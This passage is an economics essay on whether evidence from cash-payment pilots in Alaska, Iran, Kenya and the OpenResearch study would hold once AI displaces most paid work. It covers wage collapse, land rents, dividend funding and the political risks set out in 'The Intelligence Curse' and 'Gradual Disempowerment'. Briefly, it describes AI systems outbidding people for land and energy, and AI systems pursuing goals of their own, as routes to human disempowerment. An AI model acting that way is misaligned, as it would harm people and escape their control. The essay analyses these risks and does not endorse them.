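Every study of cash payments so far took place in an economy where most adults could earn money by working. If AI replaced much of that work, the economy would lose less when people chose to work less, because their work would be worth less. Payments would probably buy more goods and services, though perhaps less housing. The political findings are the hardest to apply to such an economy, because the governments of Alaska and Iran still needed their citizens as workers.

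### When an hour of work is worth less

If people work less after receiving cash, the economy loses what they would have produced:

Lost output = hours not worked × value of an hour's work

Recipients in the OpenResearch pilot worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, or about 68 a year, and earned about $1,800 less. That implies an hour of their work was worth about $26. The table shows how much they would lose in earnings by working 68 fewer hours if AI changed that hourly value.

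| Value of an hour's work | Output lost per recipient in a year | Loss per extra dollar received |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $2,720 | 24 cents |
| $26, as in the pilot | $1,800 | 16 cents |
| $5 | $340 | 3 cents |
| $1 | $68 | Less than 1 cent |

If labour's share of income fell, people working less would reduce a whole economy's output by less. Labour's share of US income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the model Korinek and Lockwood use, if everyone worked 10% fewer hours, output would fall by about 6% at that share, but by only about 1% if labour's share were 10%. They therefore expect that lost work will no longer be the main limit on redistribution, and that problems such as tax evasion will matter more. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* argues that automation should ease voters' worry about benefits discouraging work.

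But AI could raise the value of work before lowering it. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages collapse once machines reach it. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simulation based on this work, in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. In that case, the economy would lose the most output from people stopping work shortly before their work lost its value. A government that relied on today's estimates during the boom would underestimate that loss.

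Falling wages would also make it harder to fund a dividend by taxing them. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

Maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. So a government that waited for wages to collapse before creating a dividend would need another source of money.

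### When people cannot find work

Pilots measure whether people take and keep jobs available to them. In the OpenResearch study, 74% of the control group had jobs in the follow-up surveys, so most people who wanted work seem to have been able to find it. The 4-point fall in employment among recipients was mostly by choice.

Suppose AI cuts the number of jobs in a town of 1,000 adults from 700 to 400, while 650 people still want to work. A payment then leads 40 people to leave their jobs, about the effect that OpenResearch found. If employers replace them with some of the 250 people looking for work, the town still has 400 people in jobs and produces as much as before. Output would fall only if the people who left had skills that the unemployed lacked.

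Alaska's dividend may have created jobs by increasing local spending, but this effect would also be weaker if AI replaced much paid work. Jones and Marinescu assumed that $100,000 of extra local spending supports 1.9 jobs. If machines did four-fifths of the extra work, the same spending would support about 0.4 jobs, though it would still increase companies' profits.

Pilots also provide little evidence on how people would live if they wanted work but didn't have it. OpenResearch recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure, but they had chosen that time, and it was only an hour or so a week. Someone who loses a full-time job to AI would have about 40 extra hours a week without choosing to.

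For this reason, some economists would pay people only if they worked. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that found this justified only if people overlook some of the benefits of work, such as giving structure to the day, or if work benefits others by keeping society connected and politically stable. Otherwise people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work. The pilots cannot settle whether payments should require work, because nearly everyone in them lived in a community where work was normal.

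For a similar reason, the findings on training may not hold. Slightly more recipients in the German pilot enrolled in training or education, but training for a job makes sense only if the job will exist. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) suggests that competition with AI could lead people to learn fewer skills and leave them with fewer successful people to learn from.

### Cheap goods and scarce land

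In the village experiments, prices hardly rose where sellers could easily supply more. AI should let sellers do so for more products. If a dividend raises spending on a service by 20% and AI lets companies provide 50% more of it at the same cost, the price is likely to fall.

Land is different because nobody can make more of it. Korinek and Lockwood also list radio spectrum, satellite orbits and deposits of rare minerals as fixed or nearly fixed in supply. If many people have more money to spend on land, its price rises. Companies may also want the land for data centres. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an extreme case in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable in an otherwise rich economy.

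Suppose a town has 1,000 households and enough living space for 1,000 average homes. Each household earns $40,000 and spends 30% of it on rent. AI then eliminates their wages and cuts the price of everything except housing by 75%. Now 900 households live on a $12,000 dividend, while the other 100 own AI companies and receive $400,000 each. If everyone still spends 30% of their income on rent, the town's total spending on the same living space rises from $12 million to $15.24 million.

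| | Before, on a $40,000 wage | After, on a $12,000 dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent for an average home's space | $12,000 | $15,240 |
| Space the household can afford | One average home | About a quarter of one |
| Other spending, at the old prices | $28,000 | $33,600 |

Dividend households can buy 20% more goods than before but can afford only a quarter of the space. How much space they can afford depends heavily on how much the owners want to spend on housing. If the owners spent 5% of their income on housing instead of 30%, rent would fall to $5,240, and a dividend household could afford about 70% of an average home.

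The effect of a larger dividend also depends on who pays for it. If the government doubled the dividend to $24,000 by taxing the 100 owners, neither the town's total income nor its rents would change, so dividend households could afford twice as much space. If the extra money came from outside the town, rents would rise by about 21%, so landlords would receive part of the increase and dividend households could afford only 65% more space.

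The example probably overstates how scarce housing would be. Robots could build taller homes cheaply if planning rules allowed it, and people without jobs could move to places where land is cheap. The studies of Alaska, Kenya and Mexico cannot show how strong these effects would be, because most of the payments were small or temporary, while the price of land depends on the income people expect over decades.

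Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing the value of land, excluding buildings, because the tax cannot reduce the amount of land. Taking half the rent in the original example would raise $7.6 million a year, or about $7,600 per household, if all the rent were for land. In practice some of it would be for buildings, and taxing that part would discourage construction.

They expect consumption taxes to become the main source of government revenue as wages shrink. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US tax revenue, not counting the money needed for a new dividend. People receiving a dividend funded this way would get cash but also face higher prices, as Iranians did in 2010. Poorer households would probably still gain, as they did in Iran, because everyone would receive the same amount while people who spent more would pay more tax.

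### From a supplement to a main income

Nearly all the payments economists have studied supplemented other income. Alaska's dividend is about 1.5% of average income, and OpenResearch's payments were about 40% of household income. Iran's covered 80% of spending for the poorest tenth of rural families, but they were very poor and kept whatever they earned.

A person who earns $40,000 and receives a $12,000 payment has $52,000. If they lose the job and receive the same payment, their income is 70% below their old wage. The pilots measured the effects of payments that made people richer, so their results on work, spending and stress are a poor guide to the effects of payments that replace only part of a lost wage.

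Applying the pilots' results to a payment that replaces wages also assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect. OpenResearch's payments lowered employment by 0.36 percentage points per $1,000. At that rate, a $30,000 payment would lower it by about 11 points. But the drop could be far larger if many people keep working until a payment is large enough to live on and then stop. This might not matter in an economy with few jobs, but if AI had replaced only some workers, a generous payment could lead many of the others to quit.

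The payment's political weaknesses become more dangerous when people depend on it. Alaska's governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, which cost each resident roughly $1,000. If residents had been living on a dividend of $24,000 a year, the same cut would have cost each of them about $12,000. Iran's payment lost about 97% of its dollar value in just over a decade, which families survived partly because most had other income.

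A dividend large enough to be people's main income may also take a long time to fund. Korinek and Lockwood consider a distant stage in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so taxes on wages and human consumption raise little. The government must then decide what share of this capital to take each year. In their simplest model, the best share equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. They calculate that if capital grew by 20% a year and people cared more about having a steady income, the best share would be about 11%.

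| Share taken each year, from $100 of capital growing at 20% | Payment in year 1 | Payment in year 11 | Payment in year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.80 | $20 | $81 |
| 11% | $13.20 | $25 | $49 |
| 20% | $24.00 | $16 | $11 |

People who lost their wages early would want the higher rate, while their children would be better off with the lower one. The model also assumes that the government wants what is best for people and is strong enough to tax the AI systems, and both assumptions are in doubt.

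### The intelligence curse

The strongest reason to doubt these findings is the argument Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI produced most of the income, the government would have much less reason to build them.

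Drago and Laine's evidence comes from rentier states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people stayed very poor. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers' spending on their people depends on the threats the rulers face.

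Oman shows that a government can look after people whose taxes it does not need, but its people depended on a ruler judging that spending was in his interest. *The AI curse* (Korea Times, 2026) similarly argues that a society living on stipends could be "richer in goods but poorer in standing".

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers and would not run out. They suggest tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would see a similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun.

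They also doubt that governments would pay a basic income, because the tax would fall on the companies that countries were competing to build. Carvalho agrees, arguing that the owners of capital have always needed workers and will have no incentive to support a basic income once they don't. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the tokens that AI models process, and should pass such taxes now, before they lose the incentive.

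### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people control governments and the economy openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because neither works without them. Even a dictator needs people to serve as police and soldiers, and they can refuse orders. AI could do this work, and it could also help a government predict protests and stop them early.

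In this account, ordinary people can lose power without anyone planning to take it from them. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, governments adopt it to keep up with other countries, and each step makes people a little less necessary. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to write and interpret laws that few people understood.

Kulveit and colleagues see a dividend as a partial solution that creates a new problem. Suppose a worker who pays $8,000 a year in tax moves abroad. Her government loses $8,000, so it has a reason to keep her happy. If she instead lived on a $12,000 dividend, her government would save $12,000 when she left. The dividend would protect her from poverty, but it would also give the government power over her income when it no longer needed her taxes.

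### What Norway and Alaska can show

Norway is the best evidence that a democracy can remain accountable while receiving a great deal of money that doesn't come from its citizens' labour. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports that Norway's democratic accountability has stayed remarkably high on an index of the quality of government. Drago and Laine accept the example but stress that Norway had good institutions before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

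Norway's experience should reassure Americans more than people in dictatorships, because AI income would reach the United States after more than two centuries of elections. But Norway still gets about 70% of its government revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to work in its hospitals and serve in its army. Its experience shows that institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people, but not whether they would survive if it hardly needed them.

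Alaska is a closer test in one respect, because it has no income tax and gets about two-thirds of its general revenue from its fund. Its elections have stayed competitive, which is evidence that democracy can survive without a state income tax. But Alaskans are American citizens who pay federal taxes, and local employers need their labour.

Some critics doubt that resource-rich countries can teach us much. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions prevented the resource curse. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to using Norway as proof that democracies are safe. A defender of the series replied by citing the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that states dependent on the same resource develop similar weaknesses unless they built strong governments first. Daw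 (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, notes that economists still disagree about whether resources harm growth. That disagreement weakens the claim that a curse makes countries poorer, but it leaves open whether resource income makes governments less accountable.

### Owning shares and receiving a payment

The main reply to both arguments is that people would still own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if the systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. The critique concludes that a few people might end up with most of the wealth and power, but that humanity as a whole would not lose control unless the AI systems pursued goals of their own.

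This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power. It is much less comforting for ordinary people, because it describes a world in which a small minority owns nearly everything. For it to reassure them, ownership would first have to be widely spread.

Korinek and Lockwood support this idea under the name Universal Basic Capital. Shares work as insurance because their value should rise in the same circumstances that make wages fall. Suppose someone's wage falls from $40,000 to $10,000, while their $20,000 of AI shares becomes worth $200,000 and pays $10,000 a year. Their total income is then $20,000, half of what it was. But someone who bought the shares after the price rose would have to pay $200,000 for the same protection.

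Income from shares is also harder for a government to cut than a public dividend. Alaska's legislators can cut the dividend by budgeting less for it, but to take income from shareholders a government has to tax it or seize the shares, and shareholders can go to court. This protection depends on the law, however. A 50% tax would halve the income from shares, just as a vote could halve a dividend. If Congress can take half of the AI companies' shares for a public fund, a later Congress could also take shares from citizens.

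Neither shares nor a dividend gives people the power workers have when they strike. A strike stops a factory's production, but the factory keeps running if unhappy small shareholders sell their shares. Shares would protect people's income better than a dividend from the state, but they would not restore the leverage people had when their work was needed. A fund like the one Sanders proposes would offer less protection than shares people own themselves, because the government would hold the shares and Congress would decide the payment.

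### Whether people could respond in time

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that people have never had the kind of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. A single person already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, yet this rarely leads to exploitation because the powerful seldom manage to act together. The post predicts that AI will be spread among many owners who keep one another in check.

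This explains why one weak person can be safe among many strong ones, but it is less clear what happens if most people become weak at the same time. A pensioner who lives only on a state pension is safe partly because workers expect to need a pension themselves and soldiers have parents who may need one. Pensioners also vote in large numbers, which is probably the best evidence that people can keep a government's attention without working. But their votes count because officials and police carry out the results of elections, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when machines do that job.

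Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so large political conflicts could begin long before AI replaces most workers. The history of dividends partly supports this. Protests broke out across Iran when the government raised petrol prices in 2019, and Alaskans rejected a smaller dividend in 1999 by a margin of about five to one.

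*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow loss of power gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. The objection is reasonable, but the history of existing dividends is not encouraging. Alaskans have known since 2016 that the state was paying them less than the formula required, and ten years later they were still receiving less than a third of the required amount. Iran's payment shrank over more than a decade. In both cases people noticed, and most still had jobs, taxes or the threat of protest to bargain with.
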